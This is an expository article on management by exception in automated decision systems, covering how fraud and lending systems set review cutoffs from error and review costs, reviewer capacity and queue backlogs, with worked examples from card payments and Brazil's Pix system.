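# Management by exception in automated decision systems: how review thresholds are set and whether human review lasts

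## What it means to automate most decisions and review the exceptions

In management by exception, software decides the routine cases and sends only the exceptions to a person. Banks, lenders, insurers and online platforms use it where there are too many cases for staff to read individually. Someone has to choose the point at which a case stops counting as routine, and that choice determines how much work the reviewers get and which mistakes nobody will be looking for.

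### One payment, two cutoffs

Card payments are a clear example of this design. The payments company Stripe screens its customers' charges with a fraud system called Radar, which scores each payment's risk from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's documentation page *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk by default, and 75 or above means high risk. In the page's sample records, a payment that scored 23 went through, Radar blocked one that scored 92 before it reached the card network, and one that scored 68 went to the seller's manual review queue.

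The scores 65 and 75 are *cutoffs*, or *thresholds*, at which the treatment of a case changes. The range between them is the *review band*. A lender makes a *referral* when it sends an application to a person, and an insurer *pends* a claim when it holds one for human review. A *false approval* lets through a payment that Radar should have stopped, and a *false block* stops one that should have gone through. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's recommendation.

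The payment that scored 68 had already gone through before it joined the review queue. Radar allows elevated-risk payments by default, so a reviewer sees them afterwards and can refund them. If nobody reviews a payment, it stays approved. Stripe's sample record for a payment whose scoring failed also shows an authorized charge. The default outcome when a score or a review is missing is as much a part of the design as the two cutoffs, and it is easier to overlook.

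Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, put the three outcomes in general form. Let p be the probability that a case belongs to the class the system is looking for, here fraud, and let L and U be the lower and upper cutoffs. Then the system will

- approve if p < L,
- send to review if L ≤ p < U,
- block if p ≥ U.

Muric and Minton assume a *calibrated score*, one that matches observed frequency, so about 2% of payments scored 0.02 turn out to be fraudulent. A score of 68 on a scale like Stripe's need not mean a 68% chance of fraud. Calibration makes it possible to estimate errors before any outcome is known. The expected number of false approvals is the sum of p over cases below L, and that of false blocks is the sum of 1 − p over cases at or above U. The review band adds nothing to either sum because they assume that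 reviewers are always right, though real reviewers make mistakes.

The *automation rate* is the share of all cases decided without a person. The *review rate* is the share of all cases that a person examines, including any the software has already decided. The two rates can therefore add up to more than 100%. If a business gets 10,000 payments, sends 300 to reviewers and later has someone check 100 of the automatic decisions, its automation rate is 97% and its review rate is 4%.

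The cutoffs alone don't determine either rate. Muric and Minton report that their own record-matching system's scores bunch near 0 and 1, which leaves few cases in the middle. With the same cutoffs, a classifier that often gave scores in the middle would send reviewers more cases than they could handle.

### From the manager's desk to the alert queue

The idea is much older than the software. In *Shop Management* (1911), Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer best known for timing factory work with a stopwatch, described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports", initialling each one in the belief that this kept him in touch with the business. Taylor proposed an "exception principle", under which the manager should get only condensed, comparative reports. An assistant should go through even these first and point out the departures from past averages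 or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad.

Taylor's exceptions were deviations in the performance of a whole factory, and the reports behind them covered every element of its management, so the manager could see in a few minutes how everything was going. Stripe's exceptions are single doubtful payments, and a fraud reviewer's queue contains no information about the thousands of payments that went through. Taylor's principle included both the exceptions and the overall view, so a firm that gives its reviewers a queue but gives nobody a summary of the rest has adopted about half of it.

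Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception from Henry Towne in 1886 through Taylor and Gilbreth to the management writers of the 1960s and 1970s. The best known of the later books is Lester Bittel's *Management by exception* (1964), a 320-page book on systematizing and simplifying the managerial job. Although the idea was popular, Lewis (1976) observed in *Change Identification* that very little had been written about what exactly an exception is, and that nobody could manage by exception without a definition. He defined an exception as "a significant change with an identifiable cause".

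In the mid-1970s, researchers on human-machine systems adopted the idea, with a computer in the role of Taylor's assistant. A computer needs an explicit test for which cases to pass on, so Lewis's gap had to be filled. This was usually done with a cutoff, such as treating any case that scored above 65 as an exception.

### Acting unless someone objects

In aviation and other human-factors research, "management by exception" has a related but narrower meaning, in which the automation carries out an action unless a person objects. Under management by consent, it waits until the person agrees. For example, the Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Dekker and Woods reproduce a ten-step scale of control, based on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's, that places these two arrangements next to each other. At step five, the machine carries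 out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, and at step six, it goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it within a limited time.

*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot approves, mostly because it kept pilots in control. Their preference shifted toward management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot objects, when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. These are stated preferences, so they do not show which arrangement is safer. Payments businesses also face high volume and low individual stakes and, unsurprisingly, tend to manage by exception. By default, a Stripe charge with a score of 68 stands unless someone intervenes.

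A veto is only useful if it comes in time. Dekker and Woods tested this with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher, who had to manage an imagined future airspace in which aircraft chose their own routes. One aircraft lost its radio, and nobody could be sure of its altitude or plans. The group first proposed taking every incoming aircraft under control, then retreated to issuing a general warning, and finally asked whether it had to do anything at all, without reaching agreement. Intervening early was hard to justify on the evidence, but waiting would leave little time to fix anything. Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm set to a threshold does not solve this problem, because such alarms typically come too early or too late.

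The study was exploratory, with six people and a static radar picture. The problem is milder when a case doesn't change during review. A loan application stays the same while someone reads it, but a card payment does so only until the goods leave the warehouse.

### What makes a case an exception

An uncertain score is only one of the reasons for which a case reaches a person. The examples in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* include a rule that sends a payment to review if it exceeds 1,000 dollars and comes from a prepaid card. Another reviews anything over 500 dollars and lets through anything under five. Here the stake makes the exception. A payment of 5,000 dollars with a 1% chance of fraud puts 50 dollars at risk on average, while one of 20 dollars with a 50% chance puts 10 dollars at risk. A queue built on probability alone would pick the wrong one. (The formulas that combine probability,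 stake and the cost of review come in the next section.)

Other cases go to a person because of a fixed rule, whatever their score or size. Stripe gives the example of payments from cards that do not support an extra authentication step. In lending, the trigger may be a missing document, and in other fields it may be a type of case that the law reserves for human decision. Changing the cutoffs or improving the software's predictions will not remove these cases from the queue, because the rule applies however certain the prediction is.

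In practice, one queue often holds all of these exceptions, which makes changes in the review rate hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 5% to 3%, the model's confidence scores may have risen, customers may have started buying cheaper things, or someone may have deleted a rule. Anyone who wants to know whether the software has improved has to count the exceptions by cause.

### Reviewing the middle, or only the refusals

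Stripe's default design is two-sided. The software approves payments with low risk scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends those in between to people. If a business turns off automatic blocking and sends every payment scored 65 or above to a person, only one cutoff is left, and the software can still approve payments on its own but can no longer refuse them. This is a one-sided queue. Stripe mildly encourages a move in this direction when it advises customers to consider, before they write any blocking rule, whether they would rather review those payments first.

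In Muric and Minton's notation, the change amounts to raising U above 1, so that no case satisfies p ≥ U. The sum for automatic false blocks is then empty, and a person has looked at the payment of any legitimate customer who is refused. The sum for false approvals does not change, so a cardholder whose stolen number scored 23 gets no more human attention than before.

The one-sided queue is also longer, because it includes the cases at the top of the scale, where refusal is nearly certain. Reviewers will spend part of the day confirming these refusals. An organization might accept the extra work because a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, or because the law requires human involvement in every refusal. Since people review only refusals, not approvals, it would be a mistake to describe this as human review of the whole system.

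### What the automation rate leaves out

A high automation rate is good evidence that a system saves labour, but very little evidence that it is accurate. For example, two hypothetical systems, A and B, might each process the same 10,000 payments, of which 250 are fraudulent, and each approve 9,600, block 100 and send 300 to reviewers who make no mistakes.

| Treatment | Payments | Frauds among them, system A | Frauds among them, system B |
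|---|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 9,600 | 10 | 96 |
| Reviewed by a person | 300 | 145 | 94 |
| Blocked automatically | 100 | 95 | 60 |

Both systems have an automation rate of 97%, but System A makes 10 false approvals and 5 false blocks, while System B makes 96 and 40, about nine times as many errors in all. A manager who judged the systems by their review queues might well think B was safer, because B's reviewers find fraud in 31% of their cases and A's find it in 48%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when fraud is rare. Software that approved every payment would have an automation rate of 100% and still be right 97.5% of the time.

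A team that measures its results can still miss errors if it chooses the wrong measure. Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases under 900 pairs of cutoffs and tracked the share of true positives, which here are the frauds caught. They report that moving the upper cutoff made little difference, and attribute this to scores clustering near 0 and 1. But their formula adds the frauds that people catch to the frauds that the software blocks, so the expected total does not depend on the upper cutoff, however the scores are distributed. A fraud team that reported only frauds caught could lower its upper cutoff and shrink the review queue without changing that figure, while wrongly blocking more customers.

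Some errors come to light without review, as when a cardholder disputes a charge and reveals a false approval weeks later. Stripe warns that normal-risk payments can still turn out to be fraudulent. A false block is harder to detect because a payment that never happened cannot be disputed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the true outcome is seen only for cases treated in a certain way. One remedy is a *random audit*, in which people examine automatically decided cases chosen at random rather than by score. Another is to try a rival rule, the *challenger*, on a random share of cases while the current rule, the *champion*, handles the rest. Stripe alters the reported score of a small subset of payments to measure how its models perform.

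### Whether the arrangement lasts

Software is beginning to set the cutoffs too. Stripe marks its old rule for blocking the highest-risk payments as deprecated, and the replacement manages the blocking threshold automatically, according to Stripe's *Radar risk settings*. The business chooses an aim, such as more protection or more revenue, and the software sets the threshold accordingly. A *machine reviewer*, a second automated system and often a language model, can also take over cases in the review band that used to go to people.

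The reasons to expect human review to last differ by the kind of exception. Uncertain scores should become rarer as prediction improves, unless fraudsters and borrowers change their behaviour as fast as the models change. High-stakes cases will remain exceptions as long as a person's judgment is worth paying for. Exceptions made by a fixed rule last until someone repeals the rule. A falling review rate could therefore mean that human review is disappearing or that it is settling at a lasting level. Telling the two apart requires knowing how organizations set their cutoffs and whether reviewers decide the cases sent to them better than the software would have.

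## Setting the cutoffs from the costs of error and review

The standard way to choose a cutoff is to send a case to a person when the expected cost of deciding it automatically is higher than the cost of having someone review it. This is *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked it out for machines that read printed characters. In later research, to "reject" a case means to decline to classify it, which at a bank or an insurer amounts to referring it to a person.

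### Chow's rule

In 1957 Chow, who worked for the office-machine maker Burroughs, published *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, a paper on reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the machine had one channel for each possible character. It chose the character whose channel had the highest output. Bad printing or electrical noise could bring two channels' outputs close together, so a designer might have the machine give no answer whenever the second-highest output exceeded a fixed fraction of the highest.

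Chow considered this design one of many, and not necessarily the best. He assigned a weight to every outcome, including each kind of misreading and rejection, where the system gives no answer, and looked for the rule with the smallest average loss. The weights could be "loss in dollars", and they could differ between misreadings. He noted that reading a 4 as an asterisk might be less serious than reading it as a 9. Where all misreadings were equally bad, he looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate.

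He returned to the relation between those two rates in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In the same year, Hellman and Raviv (1970) stated his rule for a choice between two classes in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. The machine declines to answer if the probability that the more likely answer is right falls below a threshold, which is at least one half and depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. If an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and p is the probability of one of the two classes, the machine should decline whenever c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the machine answers only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the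 rejection cost must be below 0.5, because guessing at random costs 0.5 on average.

This version assigns the same cost to both kinds of error and has no separate term for mistakes by whoever receives the rejected case. A fraud team needs to relax both assumptions.

### Two cutoffs from five numbers

Let p again be the calibrated probability that a payment is fraudulent. The cutoffs then depend on five quantities:

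- A, the cost of a false approval
- B, the cost of a false block
- r, the cost of one review
- s, the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of fraudulent payments that the reviewer stops
- t, the reviewer's pass rate, which is the share of legitimate payments that the reviewer lets through

The expected cost of each treatment is

- approve: pA
- block: (1 − p)B
- review: r + p(1 − s)A + (1 − p)(1 − t)B

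The last line adds the price of the review, the frauds the reviewer misses and the legitimate customers the reviewer turns away. The lower cutoff L is the value of p at which approval and review cost the same. Setting the first line equal to the third and solving for p gives

L = (r + (1 − t)B) / (sA + (1 − t)B).

The upper cutoff U is the point at which blocking and review cost the same:

U = (tB − r) / (tB + (1 − s)A).

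Suppose a false approval costs $200, a false block costs $40 and a review costs $4. With a perfect reviewer, s and t are both 1 and the formulas simplify to r/A and 1 − r/B, so the review band runs from 0.02 to 0.90. A review would cost more than the expected fraud loss below 0.02, and more than the expected loss from turning away a good customer above 0.90.

If the reviewer catches 80% of frauds and passes 95% of legitimate payments, the lower cutoff becomes 6/162, or 0.037, and the upper one 34/78, or 0.436. The upper cutoff drops by more than half, even though the reviewer is right most of the time. At a score of 0.60, for example, most payments are fraudulent, and a reviewer who misses one fraud in five costs more than an automatic block. Blocking the payment costs $16 on average, because there is a 40% chance of losing $40. Sending it to the reviewer costs $4 for the review, $24 for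 the chance of a missed fraud and 80 cents for the chance of a wrongful refusal, or $28.80 in all.

The table gives the cutoffs for some other values, with A at $200 throughout and B at $40 except in the last row.

| Reviewer and costs | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, $4 a review | 0.020 | 0.900 |
| Catches 80%, passes 95%, $4 a review | 0.037 | 0.436 |
| Same reviewer, free | 0.012 | 0.487 |
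| Same reviewer, $10 a review | 0.074 | 0.359 |
| Same reviewer, $25 a review | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Same reviewer, $4 a review, false block costs $400 | 0.133 | 0.895 |

At $25 a review the band closes. To see why, imagine that there are no reviewers at all. The best single cutoff is then the score at which approving and blocking cost the same, B/(A + B), which here is one sixth. A payment with that score costs $33.33 on average whichever way the software decides it. If the imperfect reviewer takes it instead, missed frauds and wrongful refusals still cost $8.33 on average, so the review is worth $25. It is worth less at every other score. In general, there is a band only if

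r < AB(s + t − 1) / (A + B).

If the reviewer is perfect and both errors cost 1, the right-hand side is one half, which is also the limit that Hendrickx and colleagues give for Chow's rule. The condition can hold only if s + t exceeds 1, so a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin (s = t = 0.5) is never worth consulting.

The row for free review shows that even if review cost nothing, this reviewer should not see every case. Below 0.012 and above 0.487, the reviewer's mistakes would cost more than the mistakes review prevents. This matters for whether human review lasts, because the same limits apply to a machine reviewer with the same accuracy. The machine could take over the whole band for a few cents a case, but its low price would hardly widen the band.

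Raising the cost of a false block to $400 moves both cutoffs up. The upper one rises because the firm is more reluctant to refuse anyone automatically. The lower one rises because this reviewer turns away 5% of legitimate customers, and each of those mistakes now costs ten times as much. A law that requires a person to take part in every refusal therefore belongs among the fixed rules. Representing it with a very high B would also lead the firm to approve more payments without review.

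None of the five quantities describes the software, so if only its predictions improve, the right cutoffs stay the same and fewer cases fall between them.

### When the costs are unknown or vary

B is usually the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because false blocks are hard to detect and the customer may shop elsewhere from then on. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two ways around this problem. One is to set a maximum acceptable review rate and find the best performance within it, which suits a firm with a limited number of reviewers. The other is to set a maximum acceptable error rate and automate as much as possible without exceeding it.

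Either choice still commits the firm to a trade-off between errors and reviews. If it approves everything below 0.01, and a review costs $4 and is always right, it is acting as though a false approval costs $400. If the manager estimates that cost at $200, the cutoff is half what the estimate supports, since $4 divided by $200 is 0.02.

Costs also differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost c(x) that depends on the case, so each case has its own threshold. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, most of the literature assumes a constant cost, though in reality it may vary. For card payments, the cost of an error varies more than the cost of a review. If the loss from a fraud is the amount of the payment and a perfect review costs $4, the lower cutoff is 0.2 for a $20 payment and 0.0008 for a $5,000 one. Stripe's example rules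 for large payments roughly achieve the same effect.

### How many cases fall inside the band

A band from 0.1 to 0.9 is a third wider than one from 0.2 to 0.8, but it may hold several times as many cases, depending on where the scores lie.

We can work this out from the balanced case in Muric and Minton's simulations. Half of the scores come from a Beta(2, 15) distribution, which averages about 0.12, and half from its mirror image, Beta(15, 2), which averages about 0.88. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases if reviewers make no mistakes and the software decides every case they don't review with a single cutoff at 0.5. Without any review, the software would make about 1,180 errors.

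| Band | Cases added to the queue | Errors prevented by adding them | Reviews per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1,410 | 360 | 4 |
| Widened to 0.1 to 0.9 | 3,740 | 530 | 7 |
| Widened to all scores | 4,850 | 280 | 17 |

Widening the band from 0.2–0.8 to 0.1–0.9 makes the queue more than three and a half times as long, because scores cluster just outside the narrower band. The added cases are also easier. At the edges of the wider band, the software would have been right nine times in ten without review, so ten more reviews prevent about one error. This explains the diminishing returns that Muric and Minton report for all their simulated distributions. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* shows that the error rate can be calculated directly from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, because each step of the threshold adds a known number of cases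 with a known chance of error.

Muric and Minton fix a review budget and choose the cutoffs that give the best result within it. They measure results by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases labelled positive that really are positive with the share of actual positives that the system finds. In the balanced simulation, reviewing 20% of cases allows an F1 of about 0.93. On their own record-matching system, they report an F1 above 0.985 when reviewers check fewer than 3% of pairs, and close to 0.99 when they check fewer than 5%.

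The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Muric and Minton had no true labels for those record pairs, so they calculated the expected F1 from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. A badly overconfident model with the same scores would get the same expected F1. The figures show that the scores are very confident, and Muric and Minton themselves present the exercise as a demonstration that the procedure runs on real output.

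They also find that a distribution with most scores near 1 needs less review than one with most scores near 0, which they attribute to the first model's greater confidence. With their example mixture weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two distributions are mirror images, so any band centred on 0.5 holds the same number of cases in both. The difference more likely comes from F1, which ignores correctly identified negatives, so it is lower for the same number of errors when positives are rare. Because fraud is rare, a fraud team that used F1 to compare its queue with another team's could draw the wrong conclusion about its software.

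Leaving costs out also changes which cases look most urgent. If all errors are equally bad, a perfect review of a case is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a limited budget is best spent on the scores nearest 0.5. Muric and Minton state this rule and leave unequal costs and imperfect reviewers to future work. The ranking changes if a false approval costs $200 and a false block costs $40. A perfect review of a payment scored 0.50 then saves $20 on average, before subtracting the cost of the review, because the software would otherwise block the payment and lose a good customer half the time. A review of a payment scored 0.15 saves $30, so a team that started at 0.5 and worked outward would do the less valuable review first.

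### When the score is not a probability

The formula assumes a calibrated score. The usual procedure puts the model's estimated probability into the formula as if it were the true one, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* calls the plug-in rule. This rule can perform badly even when the model ranks payments well.

Suppose a team drops nine in every ten legitimate payments from its model's training data so that frauds are less rare. The model's odds of fraud will then be ten times too high. If the team applies the cutoffs calculated above for the imperfect reviewer without correcting the scores, it will get a very different policy from the one it intended.

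| | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud probability at which treatment should change | 0.037 | 0.436 |
| Actual fraud probability if the team uses those numbers on the raw scores | 0.004 | 0.072 |
| Raw scores the team should have used | 0.278 | 0.885 |

Reviewers now receive payments with a fraud risk of 0.4%, which should have been approved automatically. The upper cutoff does more damage because the software now starts blocking payments automatically at a fraud risk of about 7%, and about 93% of the customers it refuses at that score are legitimate. Each of those blocks costs $37 on average, while a review would have cost less than $9. The automation rate might still look good despite these errors.

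Long before the recent growth of automated decisions, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on images from several remote-sensing instruments. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise advise against Chow's rule for probabilities estimated from data, as nearly all are in practice. They prefer a method that Tortorella published in 2000, which only needs the scores to rank cases correctly. It uses labelled past cases to calculate the share of frauds caught and the share of good customers stopped at each possible cutoff, then picks the point where the trade-off between the two matches the costs.

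Calibration matters mainly near the cutoffs. In the example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. A team can therefore concentrate its checking on scores near L and U. Very low cutoffs are harder to check. Among 10,000 payments with a true fraud risk of 0.0008, about eight will be fraudulent, so few that it is hard to tell a risk of 0.0008 from one of 0.0012. The lower cutoff for very large payments is therefore always partly a guess.

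Scores can also be accurate overall but wrong for a particular group, such as customers in a new country. A single cutoff works only if the scores are equally reliable for every group. Hendrickx and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to set separate cutoffs for different regions of the data, which takes more labelled cases. The other is to recalibrate the scores so that one cutoff suits every region.

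A payment unlike anything in the training data is harder to handle. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, where similar past cases had different outcomes, from *novelty rejection*, where the model has seen no similar cases. Many common classifiers learn only how to separate the classes, not how usual a case is, so they may give a strange payment a score of 0.001 and let it through. A review band can't catch that payment. Catching it takes a separate check that measures how far each case is from past data and sends the distant ones to a person.

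The distinction also suggests that review may shrink less than expected as models improve. More data should make novel cases rarer, at least until customers or criminals change their behavior. But ambiguous cases can remain however much data there is, because the available information may not be enough to separate the classes. If a thief and the card's owner would produce identical records, more such records won't help, though a phone call to the owner might.

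### Predicting who will err

The formulas above use one catch rate and one pass rate for every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. For example, two payments might both score 0.10. With the costs used earlier, approving either one costs $20 on average. The first comes from a regular customer whom the reviewer can phone, so the reviewer would catch 95% of such frauds and pass 98% of such legitimate payments. Review costs $5.72 in all. The second comes from someone who may have stolen a complete set of personal details, and the reviewer would catch only 30% of such frauds and pass 90% of such legitimate payments. Review costs $21.60, so the software should approve this payment without it. Both payments are well inside the review band for the average reviewer, and no pair of cutoffs could treat them differently because their scores are the same.

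*Learning to defer* is a family of methods meant to make this distinction automatically. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who argued that deferring the cases where the model is least confident ignores how accurate the reviewer is on them. If the reviewer is just as likely to be wrong as the model, the review is wasted, and it might be better used on a case where the model is somewhat more confident but the reviewer is much more accurate than the model.

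Madras and colleagues trained two neural networks together. One classifies cases, and the other gives each case a probability of being deferred to a person. If the model keeps the case, the training loss is the model's error. If the case goes to a person, the loss is that person's error plus a fixed penalty for using their time. Training adjusts both networks to lower the expected total loss, so the classifier can be fitted to the cases it will keep, even if it does worse on the rest.

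To learn this, the system needs both the person's decision and the true outcome for every training case. Leitão and colleagues, three of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, consider the first requirement unrealistic in their field. In their running example, analysts see only the purchases where the model was least confident, perhaps 5% of the total. Nobody knows how the analysts would have done on the other 95%. Later researchers proposed filling the gaps with a model of the analysts' behaviour, but Leitão and colleagues object that a model built from difficult cases may not work on ordinary ones. An organization that already has a review band therefore lacks the data to train a replacement, unless it also pays people to review a random sample of easy cases.

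The second requirement runs into the selective labels problem, since nobody can tell whether an analyst was right to decline a purchase. In 2021, Gao and colleagues proposed learning from the money gained or lost on each action instead of from true labels. A declined purchase then counts as zero, an approved fraud as a loss and an approved legitimate purchase as revenue. Their method still needs a human decision for every training case.

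The data problem is worse for teams. Analysts may specialize in different kinds of fraud. One version of learning to defer models each analyst individually, but it needs every analyst's opinion on every training case. If ten analysts reviewed the same deferred payments, the team would get through a tenth as many as if they split the work. The methods also tend to assign every case to the best analyst, regardless of how many one person can handle.

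Leitão and colleagues have two further objections to training the networks together. First, fraud analysts use the model's score in their reviews, and a classifier that hasn't learned to handle the deferred cases produces no useful score for them. Second, if the analysts are suddenly unavailable, the software can't take over their cases. A system with an ordinary classifier and two cutoffs can do so by temporarily switching to a single cutoff, with more errors than usual but not extreme ones.

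They suggest training an ordinary classifier first and then learning separately which cases to hand over. They expect this to avoid both problems and to remove the need for a human decision on every case, but in 2022 it was still a proposal for research. Muric and Minton still see a need for practical guidance on setting two fixed cutoffs, and they designed their 2026 framework to provide it. A team can get part of the benefit of learning to defer with much less data by measuring catch and pass rates separately for a few broad types of case and calculating a pair of cutoffs for each type.

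## Setting the cutoffs from the number of reviewers: fraud and money-laundering alerts

Many fraud teams rank incoming cases by risk and set the cutoff by how many they have time to review, without calculating what a review is worth. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine, in which a model scores a batch of cases, people review a fraction of the highest-scoring ones, and the system accepts the rest automatically.

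### Ranking by score or by expected loss

The result depends on how the team ranks payments. Suppose six payments arrive, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has time to check three, and the software approves the others. A fraud costs the full amount of the payment.

| Payment | Amount | Chance of fraud | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 0.60 | $24 |
| B | $90 | 0.40 | $36 |
| C | $150 | 0.30 | $45 |
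| D | $2,000 | 0.05 | $100 |
| E | $1,200 | 0.08 | $96 |
| F | $600 | 0.10 | $60 |

A score cutoff of 0.30 fills the queue with payments A, B and C, and reviewing them prevents $105 of losses on average. Ranking payments by expected loss instead fills the queue with D, E and F, and reviewing those prevents $256 on average.

Reviewers of A, B and C find 1.3 frauds on average, while reviewers of D, E and F, the better queue, find 0.23. Many managers would first check how often reviews uncover fraud, and a team that reports this measure has a reason to stay with the score cutoff, even though it loses more money that way.

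Review capacity is a number of hours, so the length of each review matters too. If D takes 40 minutes to check and A takes five, checking A saves $4.80 a minute and checking D saves $2.50, so A should go first.

### What happens when volume doubles

The expected loss on the last case that fits into the queue is the implied price of a review. If that loss is $8, the team is acting as though a review costs $8, whatever it pays its reviewers.

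A hypothetical firm can review 200 payments a day. The table shows how many of its payments have at least a given expected loss, at its present volume and at twice that volume with the same mix of payments.

| Expected loss of at least | Out of 10,000 payments | Out of 20,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 400 | 800 |
| $8 | 200 | 400 |
| $16 | 100 | 200 |

At the present volume, reviewers have time to check payments with expected losses down to $8. If volume doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the cutoff rises to $16, so the implied price of a review also doubles. The increase would be smaller if more of the payments had similar expected losses. Every day the software then approves 200 payments that a person would have checked under the $8 cutoff, with total expected losses of roughly $2,200. The review rate falls from 2% to 1%, although the software's predictions have not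 improved.

If a review costs $4, as in the previous section's example, this team was already too small. It should have been reviewing 400 payments a day at the old volume, and should review 800 at the new one. Comparing the implied price of a review with its actual cost is therefore a quick way to tell whether to hire more reviewers.

The test can also show that a team is too large. If volume fell to 2,500 payments, the same 200 reviews would include payments with expected losses as low as $2, so the firm would pay $4 for some reviews that save less than $4. Alves and colleagues found a similar case in the *FiFAR* simulations. When people could review 50% of bank-account applications instead of 20%, the cost of errors under plain score ranking hardly changed.

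### Alerts that nobody reaches in time

Analysts may have enough time to review a day's alerts in total but too little when many arrive at once. An analyst who handles ten alerts an hour can clear 80 in an eight-hour day. But if 20 arrive together and each must be decided within half an hour, about 15 will miss the deadline, even if only 60 arrive that day.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A Pix transfer settles in seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse it. The bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the transfer goes through if nobody has decided by then. In 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims.

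The simulated team has six analysts, who take alerts in order of arrival and typically spend about six minutes on each. With a fixed cutoff, 52% of alerts expire when the analysts' hours are spread evenly over the day, compared with 2% when the same number of hours follows the daily pattern of arrivals. The scoring model is the same in both cases, so rescheduling analysts may be the cheapest improvement available to a team with tight deadlines.

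With three analysts instead of six, 77% of the fixed cutoff's alerts expire. The shortage alone would explain only about 40%, because the alerts amount to roughly five analysts' work and three people should be able to finish about 60% of them. The rest probably expire because the analysts take the oldest alerts first. When the queue is overloaded, an alert reaches the front only when its half hour is nearly over, and the transfer settles while the analyst is still reading. Taking newer alerts first would waste less of the team's time, and taking the largest expected losses first would make it harder for thieves to hide a big transfer behind many small suspicious ones.

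An expired alert also distorts the statistics. The software flagged the transfer for a person to review, but no one made a decision on it, so the transfer should count as automated. A bank that counts every alert sent to analysts as a review would report the same review rate with three analysts as with six.

### A cutoff that follows the queue

One remedy is to raise the cutoff as the backlog grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how far it should move. In their model, a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to a queue of experts. Let h be the probability that an answer is right, E the cost of an error and b the number of cases already waiting. Keeping the answer costs (1 − h)E on average. Passing it on costs M(b), which is the cost of the review plus the expected extra cost of making the queue one case longer. The system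 should pass the question on if

h < 1 − M(b)/E.

For example, if an error costs $50 and M is $5 when the queue is empty, experts should review every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If a backlog raises M to $15, they should review only those below 70%. When the queue is full, the system can't send any answers to experts. M also depends on how much of the planning period is left.

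A simple example shows why M grows. Suppose each waiting case costs w per period, the experts finish one case in a period with probability μ, and no new cases arrive. Clearing b cases then costs wb(b + 1)/(2μ) in waiting, so the last case to join adds wb/μ. The tenth case in the queue adds ten times as much as the first. M(b) is an implied price of review that changes during the day, whereas the price in the earlier table was an average for the whole day.

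Saketos and colleagues also deal with the selective labels problem. If a few answers at one confidence level happened to be right, the system could stop sending such cases to experts, and no later reviews would show that its accuracy estimate was too high. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back, so experts review more cases at the start. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions, with experts who are always right and a penalty for waiting instead of a hard deadline. The principle should carry over to fraud, but the size of the benefit may differ. Taking account of the queue made no difference when experts could finish each case before the next one arrived.

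*PixSim* includes a hard deadline and analysts who make mistakes. It compares two rules. The fixed rule alerts above one cutoff and blocks above a higher one. The other rule raises its alert cutoff as the queue grows. The last two columns give shares of the money that victims sent to thieves.

| Team and rule | Alerts that expire | Stopped before the victim's transfer settles | Lost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
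| Six analysts, fixed rule | 2% | 57% | 12% |
| Six analysts, queue-aware rule | 1% | 52% | 22% |
| Three analysts, fixed rule | 77% | 24% | 32% |
| Three analysts, queue-aware rule | 12% | 40% | 31% |

With a full team, the fixed rule loses much less money than the queue-aware rule. With half the team, the two lose about the same, but the final column makes the fixed rule look more effective than it would be for a bank acting alone. The simulation applies one rule to every bank in Brazil, so a transfer that gets past the victim's bank may still be stopped when the thieves try to move the money on, which a single bank can't count on. Zeimarani and colleagues advise using the share stopped before settlement to judge what a paying bank achieves by itself. On that measure, the queue-aware rule is 16 percentage points ahead with three analysts.

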